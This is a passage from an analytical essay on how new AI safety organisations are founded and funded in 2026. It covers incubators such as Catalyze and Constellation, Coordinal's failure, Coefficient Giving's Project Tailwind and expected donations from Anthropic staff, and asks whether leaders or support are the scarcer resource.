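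The new institutes are also trying to grow quickly. According to an advertisement for operations staff on the *Opportunities Board*, Resolution will grow to more than 60 people within six months. At launch, its founders had talked of 40 to 80 in two years. Tsimerman's institute is aiming for 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten, and is still looking for more funders. At that pace, skill in hiring and managing people becomes important within months.

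The main difficulty therefore seems to have moved from getting a funder's attention to finding experienced people, at least for well-known founders. That favours the leadership-shortage view for large organisations in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about an unknown researcher who wants to pay three people for half a year, because none of the 2026 cases is similar.

### Whether researchers make good leaders

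Hobbhahn argues, against Kidd's worry about temperament, that researchers can learn to lead. He writes that he knows many people who have never led research but could run a programme for three to ten colleagues. He expects they would make many mistakes at first but would learn. He thinks excellent management is hard but achievable, and depends mostly on whether an organisation prioritises it.

Habryka and Nanda want founders to have good judgement about research problems. Resolution's founders make a related argument, that universities put some successful young scientists in charge of bigger laboratories partly because recognising good research judgement in others is a skill that comes from long experience. A manager without that skill would have to choose people by their reputations or on someone else's opinion.

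Irving's plans show how closely understanding research and managing staff are connected. Resolution will pursue several lines of research, any of which may fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would not move all the money to the most promising one, even if superintelligent AI seemed very near. Extra spending on a single line brings diminishing returns, and researchers who feared losing their resources overnight would find it hard to work well.

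Several organisations divide the job of leading them. Irving is Resolution's chief scientist, and Resolution has advertised for someone to run the rest of the organisation. Tsimerman is his institute's scientific director. The Center for AI Safety, which the researcher Dan Hendrycks leads, appointed Devin Kim as president in June 2026; Kim had run technical infrastructure at Elon Musk's company xAI (CAIS, 2026). At RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, cryptographers and other researchers instead organise the institute as well as lead it, which RESI presents as a distinguishing strength. RESI is too new for anyone to know whether this works.

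Organisation size probably explains much of the disagreement. Hobbhahn is talking about teams of up to ten, where the leader can follow everyone's research and management is mostly supervision. Resolution wants someone who has managed growth to 200 people. A researcher who leads a small team well may be unable to run a much larger organisation, which is a reason to find a partner before it grows.

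Mistakes in research judgement are also harder to detect than management mistakes. An organisation that fails to pay its staff will find out within a month. Jeremy, the commenter who praised how well MATS is run, says it dropped the mentors who worked on real problems. If so, good management didn't prevent the mistake and may have spread its effects. It therefore seems safer to start with research judgement and hire managers than to do the reverse, although nobody appears to have compared researcher-led organisations with generalist-led ones.

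Resolution also offers researchers a way to lead without founding anything. Its research directors will control their own teams' direction, culture and hiring, while the wider organisation raises money and handles security. In 2023, a commenter on Hobbhahn's essay proposed a stricter arrangement in which new groups would be fully subordinate to existing organisations, fearing that many independent groups would leak dangerous findings or quarrel.

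One team that studies agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, has already joined Resolution, partly to use AI to speed up its own work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member recalls worrying that Resolution's work on automating research might also make AI more capable. The team joined after deciding that this was unlikely, but doesn't want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Researchers who get support by joining an organization give up some control over what their work is associated with.

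A great researcher who becomes a manager also does less research. When Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The comparison applies more strongly to directing an institute. Tsimerman may still achieve more by drawing dozens of mathematicians into the field than by working on the problems himself, but this depends on how well he recruits and guides them.

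### How many researchers try, and what happens to the others

MATS reports that about 10 per cent of its alumni have founded organisations. This is a share of people, so three alumni who start one group together count three times. It doesn't show how many of the organisations survived or how large they became. Depending on what MATS treats as an organisation, both a three-person research group funded by a short grant and a company with investors could count.

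The figure looks high beside Zurek's estimate that the number of new AI safety organisations each year is in the low tens. If it held, two MATS programmes the size of the one in summer 2025 would produce about 20 founders. Even if most of them founded in pairs, they would start a large share of the field's new organisations. Either MATS has become one of the main sources of founders, or its count includes projects that Zurek would have left out.

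The 10 per cent figure also doesn't show that MATS turned researchers into founders, and Kidd claims little credit for it. MATS publishes no founding rate for rejected applicants, and people drawn to a selective programme may be unusually enterprising. But the figure may also understate MATS's effect, because it leaves out fellows who later joined someone else's new organisation.

The founders above all got far enough to be noticed. Few people write publicly about an organisation they failed to start, but two of the people who replied to Hobbhahn in 2023 described being stuck. One was a machine-learning engineer who had led a team in industry and then worked alone on alignment research for about a year and a half. Many safety teams had rejected the engineer, who wanted to start an organisation and had enough ideas to occupy several employees. The engineer later added that the comment had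 led to a good job. This may also have been good for the field, but it did not produce a new organisation.

The other was a researcher who had worked full-time for about four months on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Several friends with PhDs were willing to leave software jobs for a year if they had funding. The researcher had applied to a few incubators and investment funds without success, and thought a co-founder would have improved some of the applications. This fits the support-shortage view, since willing people lacked money and a co-founder. Nanda would probably reply that four months is too little experience, and the funders may have thought so too.

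Hobbhahn wrote that he would give more than $500,000 for a year to each of two other researchers, Jesse and Kaarel, both fairly junior, to develop their ideas. Jesse Hoogland, who worked on singular learning theory, went on to Timaeus and became a co-founder of Resolution three years after the essay. Kaarel was the research lead of Cadenza Labs, which had formed during a MATS programme and was asking readers for further funding when the essay appeared.

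## What incubators provide and what has come of them

In 2023 Kay Kozaronek, a co-founder of Cadenza Labs, and two others started Catalyze Impact, an incubator for similar organisations. Their proposal on the funding website Manifund began with the same complaint as Hobbhahn's essay, that AI safety had too few research jobs for the talented people who wanted them. They had asked aspiring founders what stood in their way and designed the programme around the answers. Several other programmes now offer different mixtures of the same kinds of help.

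### What each kind of help is meant to prevent

Without money to live on, some capable people never try to start an organisation. Catalyze planned to pay participants $2,400 a month and house them in London because it expected that some could not otherwise come. It also worried that cutting the programme from three months to two would deter senior people by leaving them less time to prepare for fundraising. MATS will pay $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, in the programme that starts in January 2027.

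Co-founder matching helps researchers who don't know how to run an organisation and generalists who have no research idea to build on. When Kidd gave Catalyze $15,000 in 2023, he wrote that many MATS participants wanted to found organisations, but that most had no experience as entrepreneurs and knew few suitable partners. A trial period lets partners find out whether they work well together before they share a bank account and staff.

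Advice is meant to stop founders from repeating known mistakes or choosing a problem that doesn't matter. It could partly make up for a lack of the independent understanding that Habryka wants founders to have. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded Wiser Human during Catalyze's pilot, said weekly criticism from Catalyze's mentors sharpened the team's thinking in a way that would have been impossible outside the programme.

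A shared office prevents isolation. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses more than 25 organisations on seven floors. It compares the area to Silicon Valley, arguing that organisations close together find staff and funders more easily and that their people pick up knowledge nobody writes down.

Fiscal sponsors and back-office services handle payroll and contracts so that founders can spend that time on research. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists Beacon; Ashgro, which sponsors only AI safety projects; and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mostly serves research groups at universities. According to *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, founders without such help end up coordinating everything, then hire to fill the most visible gap when an operations manager would free more of their time. The post's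 author does operations work and so has a stake in this diagnosis.

Introductions to funders are meant to help good projects that no funder has heard of. Catalyze explains in *AI safety seed funding network* that it recruits donors who can give at least $15,000 a year and investors who can put in at least $20,000. The founders it supports present their plans to these donors and investors.

### Which programme offers what

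MATS's founding track takes people who may still be looking for a project. Its mentors from the incubator Halcyon Futures expect rough ideas, not polished pitches, according to MATS's page on the Halcyon stream. The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a 13-week programme of workshops, mentoring and a three-day camp for researchers deciding whether to start a company. The programme now has an AI track. Catalyze also helps people choose a problem. It has moved from teaching a group to advising founders one at a time, according to a March 2026 copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*.

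Halcyon and Seldon Lab fund new organisations. Halcyon is both a non-profit and an investment fund, and looks for accomplished leaders from other fields. It makes grants, invests, and advises people on changing careers. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, Halcyon also holds private retreats where new leaders meet established researchers and funders. Seldon Lab backs only companies, mostly in AI security and in testing AI systems for safety, and invests up to $500,000 in each, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

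Constellation's Founders Residency is for people who have already settled on what to build. The first cohort, of three to six teams, will work in Berkeley from 11 January to 2 July 2027. Each team gets desks for up to four people and regular meetings with a member of Constellation's staff, who introduces the team to potential hires and funders. The residency has no curriculum, only a review around the fourth month. Constellation offers no money, fiscal sponsorship or back-office help, and takes no share of the organisation. Teams may also join other schemes, such as Project Tailwind, which the next section covers.

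| Programme | When it helps | Money | Co-founder | Back office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS founding track | Choosing a project and starting it | Stipend for 12 weeks, sometimes longer | Other fellows | Not advertised |
| 5050 | Deciding whether to found | Not advertised | Other participants | Not advertised |
| Catalyze | Choosing a problem and starting up | Stipend and introductions to donors | Introductions | Referrals to advisers |
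| Halcyon | Starting up | Grants and investment | Not advertised | Not advertised |
| Seldon Lab | Starting a company | Investment | Not advertised | Help with legal structure |
| Constellation residency | After settling on a plan | Introductions to funders | Not required | None |

Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that established organisations have their own reputations and contacts. It says the "hard part is in between", when founders have a plan, perhaps some early funding and the start of a team, but not yet the staff or relationships to continue. The table broadly supports this. A non-profit that has left MATS or Catalyze with its first grant can get desks from Constellation, payroll from a fiscal sponsor and salaries from a large funder, but it has to apply for each separately. Seldon combines money with practical help, but only for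 companies. No programme in the table dependably supports a non-profit from its first small grant until it can pay a full team.

Constellation adds that founders at this stage lack good colleagues and candid feedback more than they lack money. But it expects most of its teams to arrive with funding, so it will mainly meet founders for whom money is no longer the obstacle. It also offers colleagues and feedback, not money. One founder who reached this stage without enough funding came to a different conclusion.

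### The Catalyze pilot

Catalyze, an incubator that meant to help others find early funding, was short of early funding itself. It originally wanted $635,000 for a three-month programme with up to 20 participants, and thought it could run a reduced version for $260,000. By spring 2024 it had raised about $130,000 and planned something smaller.

Catalyze Impact's pilot ran from November 2024 to early 2025. According to its call for applications, participants first worked online on joint projects to find out whether they suited each other. Pairs who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze thought suitable, then spent January in London, with mentors, office hours and a chance to meet funders. According to Catalyze Impact, more than 200 people applied and 11 organisations came out of the pilot.

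The 11 worked on a range of problems. According to Catalyze Impact's announcement, Luthien planned to turn research on AI control (ways of keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to misbehave) into usable software. TamperSec was building a box that detects tampering with AI chips. More Light protected employees who report wrongdoing at AI companies, and Netholabs recorded the brains of mice with the aim of emulating whole brains. Some of the work had begun earlier. TamperSec's founder had worked on the project full-time since September 2024 and also had support from three other programmes and funders, so Catalyze can claim only part of the credit.

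The announcement lists 16 founders. Seven of the 11 organisations had only one, which is surprising for a programme that put finding a co-founder first. The other nine founders had partners, a share close to Catalyze's target of three in five participants still working with a co-founder from the programme four months after it ended. But some of those partners may have known each other before the programme, and Catalyze's later report on Manifund doesn't include a figure for this target.

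The result Catalyze quotes most often comes from its participants, who estimated in the Manifund report that the programme had sped up their progress by about 11 months on average. By September 2025, Catalyze was saying that the programme had either made it possible for participants to found their organisations or saved them 11 months on average. The two versions may not measure the same thing. Someone who would never have founded an organisation without Catalyze has no number of months to report, so the average may leave out the people the programme helped most, or may include a guess for them.

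At the end of the London phase, 85 per cent also said their time there had been worth at least three times what they would otherwise have done with it. That is strong praise, but they had just spent weeks with the organisers, and some were hoping for money from the organisers' contacts. They also had no way to check their estimates of how long they would have taken alone.

### What the 11 organisations raised, and how many are left

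Catalyze has not published how many of the 11 still operate, but based on public sources, at most nine do. The other two, Lyra Research and participant Jacques Thibodeau's Vectis AI, merged to form Coordinal Research, which has since closed. Several of the remaining nine may also have closed without announcing it.

Within two months of its founding, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 of the $500,000 it wanted from Catalyze's donors. Coordinal had raised $110,000. Wiser Human had raised $15,000 and was seeking $400,000. By March 2026 Catalyze had helped to start about 15 organisations and said that most had raised six- or seven-figure sums, which would mean that at least eight had raised $100,000 or more.

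In 2023 Catalyze set a stricter target of having at least 30 per cent of its organisations each raise more than $1 million within a year. For the pilot, that would mean four of the 11. "Six or seven figures" could mean $100,000 or $9 million, so nobody outside Catalyze can tell whether it met the target. Catalyze deserves credit for publishing its targets in advance, which few programmes do, but publishing the results against them would be more useful.

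Raising $100,000 is also weak evidence that an organisation will last, as the failure of Coordinal Research shows. Ronak Mehta joined Catalyze after finishing a MATS fellowship and quitting a job as a machine-learning engineer. Mehta's organisation, Coordinal, aimed to build a platform on which a researcher could describe an experiment and have AI agents carry it out. In a May 2026 post, Mehta explained why the organisation had failed.

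Mehta parted with a first partner at the end of the Catalyze programme and began working with Thibodeau. They lived on their savings while they applied to four funders, but none of them gave any money. In April 2025 someone at a shared office reintroduced them to a funder who had turned them both down at Catalyze, and after a carefully written email they raised $125,000. Mehta registered a company in one day, but payroll, taxes, intellectual property agreements and two more separations took much longer. Thibodeau left in October 2025, and the next partner, whom Mehta met that autumn, left in January 2026.

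Mehta says $125,000 was enough to keep trying but not enough to succeed. More than half went on computing and contractors, and the rest would not have paid two people in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. Grant decisions could take half a year, with no contact in the meantime, while Mehta was spending $5,000 of savings a month. Mehta now thinks that a founder needs six to 12 months without thinking about fundraising, and that grants below what the work requires may do more harm than good. Constellation calls this stage the hard part, and in Mehta's case money was one of the things missing.

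Mehta also accepts much of the blame. The job combined running an organisation, doing research and building cloud software, and Mehta did too much of it alone, showed the product to almost nobody for a year and ignored doubts about the partnerships. In a final push that cost about $30,000, Mehta roughly tripled the system's score on a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, and thought this work should have been done six to ten months earlier. In any case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and similar products had come to include much of what Coordinal had built, a problem that more money would not have fixed.

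Mehta had earlier told Catalyze that Coordinal could not have existed without it. That may well be true, and Coordinal is a success by Catalyze's measure because it started and raised a six-figure sum. The field gained technical results that newer AI models had already matched, and a very honest account of failure. A programme that adds founders without supporting them later will produce more cases like this one.

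### Why Rethink Priorities stopped

In 2023, the Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, tried a different method, starting with ideas and then looking for people. On its page *Existential Security Incubation*, the team offered researched project ideas, help in forming a founding team, seed funding, operational support and contacts. It had also provided fiscal sponsorship for an earlier project, Condor Camp. The team gave up this package, one of the most complete anyone had offered, after about eight months.

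Ben Snodin, who led the work, explained the decision at the end of that year. The team had collected around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four of them. That led to one new organisation, which would prepare students for careers in US policy, and to one advocacy project that the team ran itself. The work had taken about two and a half years of staff time. Snodin estimated that five similar people would launch about two projects a year.

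He gave three main reasons for stopping. First, money was harder to find than the team had expected, even allowing for the general decline since 2022, and funders were sceptical of incubation in particular. Second, the focus on AI narrowed the pool of founders. They needed to know the field and its people and to care strongly about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do harm. Experience of selling products counted for less. Third, very talented founders were hard to find. The team ran a full founder search for only one project, and few of the candidates knew much about US policy careers.

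Snodin warned that he had little confidence in his judgement of the founders, which weakens the case as evidence of a leadership shortage. He had completed only one full search, for a job that needed unusual knowledge, and could not offer candidates much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced. Several promising people who already knew the field also asked the team for help unprompted, but it could do little for them. A team that starts from its own ideas has to find someone who fits each one, so it will see a shortage of founders even when capable people have ideas of their own.

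Snodin also noticed that many of the projects didn't need a new organisation, because an existing group could have taken them on more easily as a new line of research. A commenter with similar experience agreed, and thought large think tanks could launch projects faster because they already have the staff, reputation and back office. Resolution now offers research teams a similar arrangement.

Snodin correctly expected funding to improve within one or two years, so his first reason for stopping no longer applies. The other two remain untested, and other groups are now trying to start incubators. The field-building organisation Kairos advertised in September 2026 for someone to design and lead a new incubator with two years of funding, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Head of Labs*. Talos Network, which trains people for work on European AI policy, is piloting an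 incubator for new policy organisations in Europe and is also looking for someone to run it. Both groups planned an incubator before they had a leader for it, so people may now be harder to find than money, at least for running an incubator. In 2023, money was harder to get.

### The credibility trap

If Zurek is right that the research career path keeps out some potential founders, the problem reinforces itself. Incubators look for credibility, so they admit many people from research programmes. Their graduates become the most visible founders, which makes research look like necessary preparation for founding, and incubators keep selecting for it. Someone who would run an organisation very well but be an average researcher may never get the chance.

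There is some evidence for this. Catalyze described its ideal technical participant as someone who had, for example, worked as a safety researcher or completed MATS. Constellation wants plans that founders have already tested with experts, often through other fellowships, and asks for references. Dhyani of Luthien had been through MATS, as had Mehta and Thibodeau, and their two organisations raised six-figure sums from the pilot's donors. The founders of Wiser Human came from digital risk management and raised $15,000. Three organisations are too few to prove anything, and the projects differed in many other ways.

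Credentials can also prove insufficient later, when someone seeks funding. In early 2026 Coefficient Giving and Mehta discussed a budget for a team that would automate the replication of research. Mehta asked for $1 million for a year. In April the funder declined, citing too little research experience, although Mehta had been a postdoctoral researcher in computer science and a MATS fellow. Mehta thinks that non-profit funders favour research credentials and ideas people already agree on, that investors favour security software companies will buy, and that unusual safety work therefore gets money from neither.

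However, Catalyze also wanted generalists, and required of them only the understanding that one of BlueDot's introductory courses provides. Halcyon's stream at MATS takes generalists with at least five years of experience in fields such as recruitment, but the main project it offers them is searching a database of thousands of people for matches with organisations that Halcyon backs. That work is valuable, but it will not turn many of these generalists into founders.

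Whether this is a trap depends on how well the people left out would have done. Habryka and Nanda would say that incubators are right to look for research experience, because founders need it. Snodin's account partly supports them, since his projects needed people who knew the field. In 2023 Catalyze also thought it was more likely to run short of researchers with a good proposal than of people with entrepreneurial experience. If that is still true, admitting more generalists would produce more organisations only if researchers with ideas were willing to join them.

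The same question applies to the people who run incubators. In *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), Habryka told Austin Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting one, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field they wanted to serve. He made a tentative exception for Chen, whose new incubator, Surplus, backs software and media projects. Snodin similarly advised that most people considering an incubator should found something else first. Kidd had similar reservations about funding Catalyze, because two of its three founders had little experience of building organisations. He gave the money anyway, partly because nobody else was offering to do the job, and disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and had co-founded the office it planned to use.

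### Good selection or useful help

All the larger incubators publish impressive totals. Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, writes in his Founder Lodge profile that in two years it helped launch more than 20 organisations and helped them raise over $300 million. 5050 has helped launch 78 companies, most of them outside AI safety, according to Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future*. ARIA, the British government's research agency, reports in *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years* that 5050's two UK groups included 86 scientists and engineers, who founded 26 companies and raised more than £7.75 million. That is about £300,000 per company. A single success can dominate such figures. Goodfire, which is in the portfolio of Halcyon's investment fund, raised $150 million in one round.

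These totals don't measure how much the programmes helped, because incubators may admit people who would have founded organisations anyway. Suppose that 200 people apply to an incubator and that 30 of them would found an organisation within a year without help. The interviewers judge well, and the 20 people they admit include 12 of those 30. Even if the programme has no effect, 12 of its 20 participants (60 per cent) will have founded something a year later, compared with 18 of the 180 rejected applicants (10 per cent).

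In general, the gap that anyone can observe is the sum of two quantities:

observed gap = (what participants achieved − what they would have achieved without the programme) + (what they would have achieved without the programme − what rejected applicants achieved)

The first bracket is the effect of help and the second is the effect of selection. Both depend on how the participants would have done on their own, which nobody can observe but a comparison group can help estimate. Without a comparison group, the whole gap could be attributed to either help or selection.

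If researchers lack support, an incubator's help should explain much of the gap in outcomes between founders who went through one and those who didn't. If leaders are rare, most of the gap should come from selection, and an incubator is useful mainly for finding the few good founders and vouching for them to funders. That would still be worth paying for, but a funder could probably get it for less through good interviews. Catalyze's pilot was highly selective, with fewer than one in 12 applicants among the 16 founders it announced.

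In reply to the claim that great founders need no help, Kidd says that Y Combinator has produced great companies. This argument has the same difficulty, since Y Combinator may have improved those companies or may just have been good at choosing them. A later section covers trials of accelerators in other fields, but nobody has run one in AI safety.

Seldon Lab was raising money on Manifund for a second group of five to ten companies. It reported that its first group, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, had together raised more than $10 million. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what difference Seldon Lab had made, Esben Kran, one of its founders, replied that it had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, had kept out an investor who might have ruined one company's mission, and had helped companies write a public purpose into their legal form.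 He added that Workshop Labs had independently credited Seldon with the success of its own funding round.

This list is a better answer than a total because each item is a specific event that someone could check with the companies. The $565,000 is under 6 per cent of the $10 million, though the Workshop Labs round would add to it. Kran also conceded that Seldon had changed the companies' strategies less than it might have, because the founders had strong opinions of their own, most of them good, as one would expect of well-chosen founders. But the list depends on a judgement of what would have happened without Seldon, and Kran, as the founder of an accelerator that is raising money, is not the best person to make that judgement.

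Seldon also wrote that if its second group failed, the most likely reason would be that good applicants chose jobs at AI companies instead. In 2023 Catalyze had blamed a lack of jobs and support, but by September 2025 it wrote that funding existed and that "not enough talented founders" were building organisations. It was advertising for someone to search for them. Catalyze turned away most applicants to its pilot. Knowing what they did next would help show whether it was short of founders or of places, but it has published results only for the people it accepted.

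## Funders looking for founders

Like Catalyze, the field's largest funder now thinks founders are scarce. It still assesses the proposals it receives, but it also recruits people to found organisations that nobody has proposed.

### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, including $352 million committed in August alone. These totals combine grants to new and established organisations, so a funder can triple its spending without finding many founders. Resolution's $160 million went to a new organisation, but Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Both were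 already established.

Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects other donors to arrive and wants them to find organisations that can use their money well. Hiring and planning take time, so it would rather pay an organisation now than in two years. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own in late 2025 and the couple's foundation had roughly $10 billion more. They want to give nearly all of it away as fast as they can, but their fortune keeps growing.

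Staff of AI companies could soon add much more. Shares in Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own charitable fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic will add up to three for every one they give, which would be worth roughly another $53 billion. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their holdings, or $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing for the sale describes those pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

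Very little of this money can move yet. Employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until that November. Some employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts later, and these have no deadline for payouts. The sums also depend on the share price. The estimated value of the company's and employees' shares fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion in four days.

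Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, that would be about four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. By comparison, non-profits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change, according to Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025).

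The money could also disappear. Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), written for a strategy summit in October, begins by asking how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value or revenue, say 80 per cent, within two years. Chen collected comments from about five people. One reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established funders, including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are exposed to the same crash. Another comment was that this might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth far less in such a world.

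A founder who hires 50 people on the strength of expected gifts could be in trouble if the gifts don't arrive. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, many charities were relying on grants promised by its charitable arm, the Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports one donor's view that gifts of Anthropic shares are safer, because nobody could claw them back as happened with the Future Fund's grants. Even so, a cautious researcher might hesitate to leave a job for an organisation that depends on future gifts of shares. A funder can remove much of that worry by committing several years' money at the start.

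### How a funder recruits a founder

Coefficient Giving uses the term "active grantmaking" for creating projects instead of waiting for applications. Its staff identify an important gap and sketch an organisation that could fill it. They then search for someone who could run it and try to persuade them to accept a grant. The founder can reshape the plan to suit their own strengths and views on strategy.

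Suppose the staff decide that AI companies need better software for detecting attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They would sketch a project to build it, look for an experienced security engineer, and offer to pay that person to start. The engineer might have been able to found the organisation a year earlier, but may not have known that anyone would fund it.

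In late 2025 Coefficient Giving said it had funded dozens of projects on advanced AI in the past ten years, but that perhaps most of the useful activities it could think of had no significant project working on them. It said the main reason was a lack of promising applications to it and other funders. Its examples of these gaps included ways to verify international AI treaties, better tracking of AI incidents, and policy work in countries that funders had neglected. In May 2026 it still had dozens of projects it wanted someone to start, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies.

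Active grantmaking takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing grants or answering applications. Coefficient Giving tried to hire recruiters to search for founders, and offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate for the recruiting job. By May 2026 it had also closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work. Closing a call reduces the number of applications, which weakens any later complaint that too few arrive.

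Coefficient Giving says it has recruited founders this way several times with great success, though it hasn't said exactly how many. If that's right, some capable people were available and hadn't applied, which is evidence against the strictest version of the leadership-shortage view. But the people it recruits probably already had good jobs. If a new organisation's director used to lead research at another safety organisation, the field has gained less than the funder's record suggests.

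Rethink Priorities also started from its own ideas and struggled to find founders who fitted them. Coefficient Giving has the advantage that it can offer years of secure pay and lets the founder change the idea. If it succeeds more often with the same kind of search, that would suggest Rethink Priorities lacked money and flexibility more than candidates.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an open call for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the project's three tiers of funding.

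| Tier | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Start something large with an outstanding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

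The smallest funding tier covers the package that Marius Hobbhahn asked for in 2023, and would have spared Ronak Mehta of Coordinal months of fundraising. Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity, and seed applicants can use a fiscal sponsor. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for a larger grant after three months.

Coefficient Giving wants founders to pay themselves properly and to offer salaries that can compete for good staff. It tells people who hesitate over pay to get in touch anyway, because the problem is usually solvable. This matters especially for employees of the leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. But employees with large stakes in their company may care more about the shares than the salary.

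Coefficient Giving is also searching for founders directly. According to its *About Project Tailwind*, it is setting up a programme of talent scouts, offering a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations. Its stated reason is that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". It offers no figures for this, and a funder advertising for founders has an obvious reason to say it. Scouts and bounties can only find people who are already capable of founding something, so they would be a poor use of money if almost nobody was.

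The terms remove several obstacles, but not all of them. Coefficient Giving doesn't list co-founder matching or payroll services among its offerings. It asks promising candidates for a proposal describing their record and plans, invites the best to a short meeting, and then aims to decide quickly. It won't answer every submission, and it automatically discards those its software judges to be AI-written, so a capable newcomer could get no reply and never learn why.

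Coefficient Giving also doesn't want everyone to found something. It advises applicants to talk first to people already working on the problem, and it accepts proposals for new teams inside existing organisations. Ben Snodin reached a similar conclusion at Rethink Priorities. A count of new organisations would miss these internal teams, though each needs a leader.

Coefficient Giving did not know how much interest to expect, and as of early December it does not appear to have published how many people applied or received money. Results may come sooner from another open call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The call closed on 23 October, and Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks.

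### Why good applications may be missing

Suppose a funder wants an organisation to work on verifying AI treaties, and no good proposal arrives. Perhaps nobody could run it, or perhaps an engineer at a satellite company could but has no co-founder and can't spend three months writing a plan. The engineer may not know that anyone would fund such work, or may have approached a funder last year, waited months for an answer and taken another job. The funder can't tell from the lack of proposals which of these happened.

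Poor communication seems especially likely to be a problem for several of Coefficient Giving's gaps. Securing the software that companies use to train models, for example, requires skills that are more common in the security industry than in AI safety, and people in that industry may not read the websites where safety funders advertise. Hobbhahn suspected that funders and founders were each waiting for the other. That is less plausible now that Tailwind publishes a list of projects it would like to see, but the list has been public for only three months.

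Other evidence suggests that good applications are plentiful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has evaluated proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalls struggling to find worthy applications in 2021, finding plenty in 2024 and seeing even more in 2025. The latest round had over 200 applications after a first filter. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (July 2026), he wrote that he would happily have seen his choices from that round receive vastly more money than the fund had.

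Coefficient Giving and Mowshowitz may both be right, because they count different things. Coefficient Giving looks for a good applicant for each activity on a list, while Mowshowitz judges whether the people who apply deserve money. Researchers could send in 50 good proposals on popular subjects and none on treaty verification. Many of the fund's applicants were also established organisations seeking more money, so their quality is weak evidence about new founders. Mowshowitz may also accept projects that Coefficient Giving would turn down.

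The Survival and Flourishing Fund receives more good proposals than its money and its evaluators' time can cover, which fits the support-shortage view. Coefficient Giving reports unspent money but attributes it to having too few staff to investigate grants, which could happen even if there were plenty of good founders. The unspent money therefore doesn't show a leadership shortage.

### Too few people to judge proposals

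Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that roughly 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious AI safety grantmaking. Coefficient Giving, which employs some of them, said in September that staff time was the main limit on what it could achieve. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In May it estimated that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

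A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, 30 to 60 grantmakers could handle between $0.9 billion and $6 billion a year. They could handle an extra $4 billion from AI company staff only if nearly all of them directed money at the $100 million rate.

Grantmakers can each direct more money by making larger grants, and Coefficient Giving has done so. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for reducing global catastrophic risks came this year. Investigating a $50 million grant to a famous researcher takes far less time than investigating 100 grants of $500,000 to unknown researchers, so a shortage of grantmakers hurts unknown founders most. This shortage could explain why the most prominent founders of 2026 got money within weeks while Ronak Mehta waited months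 for decisions.

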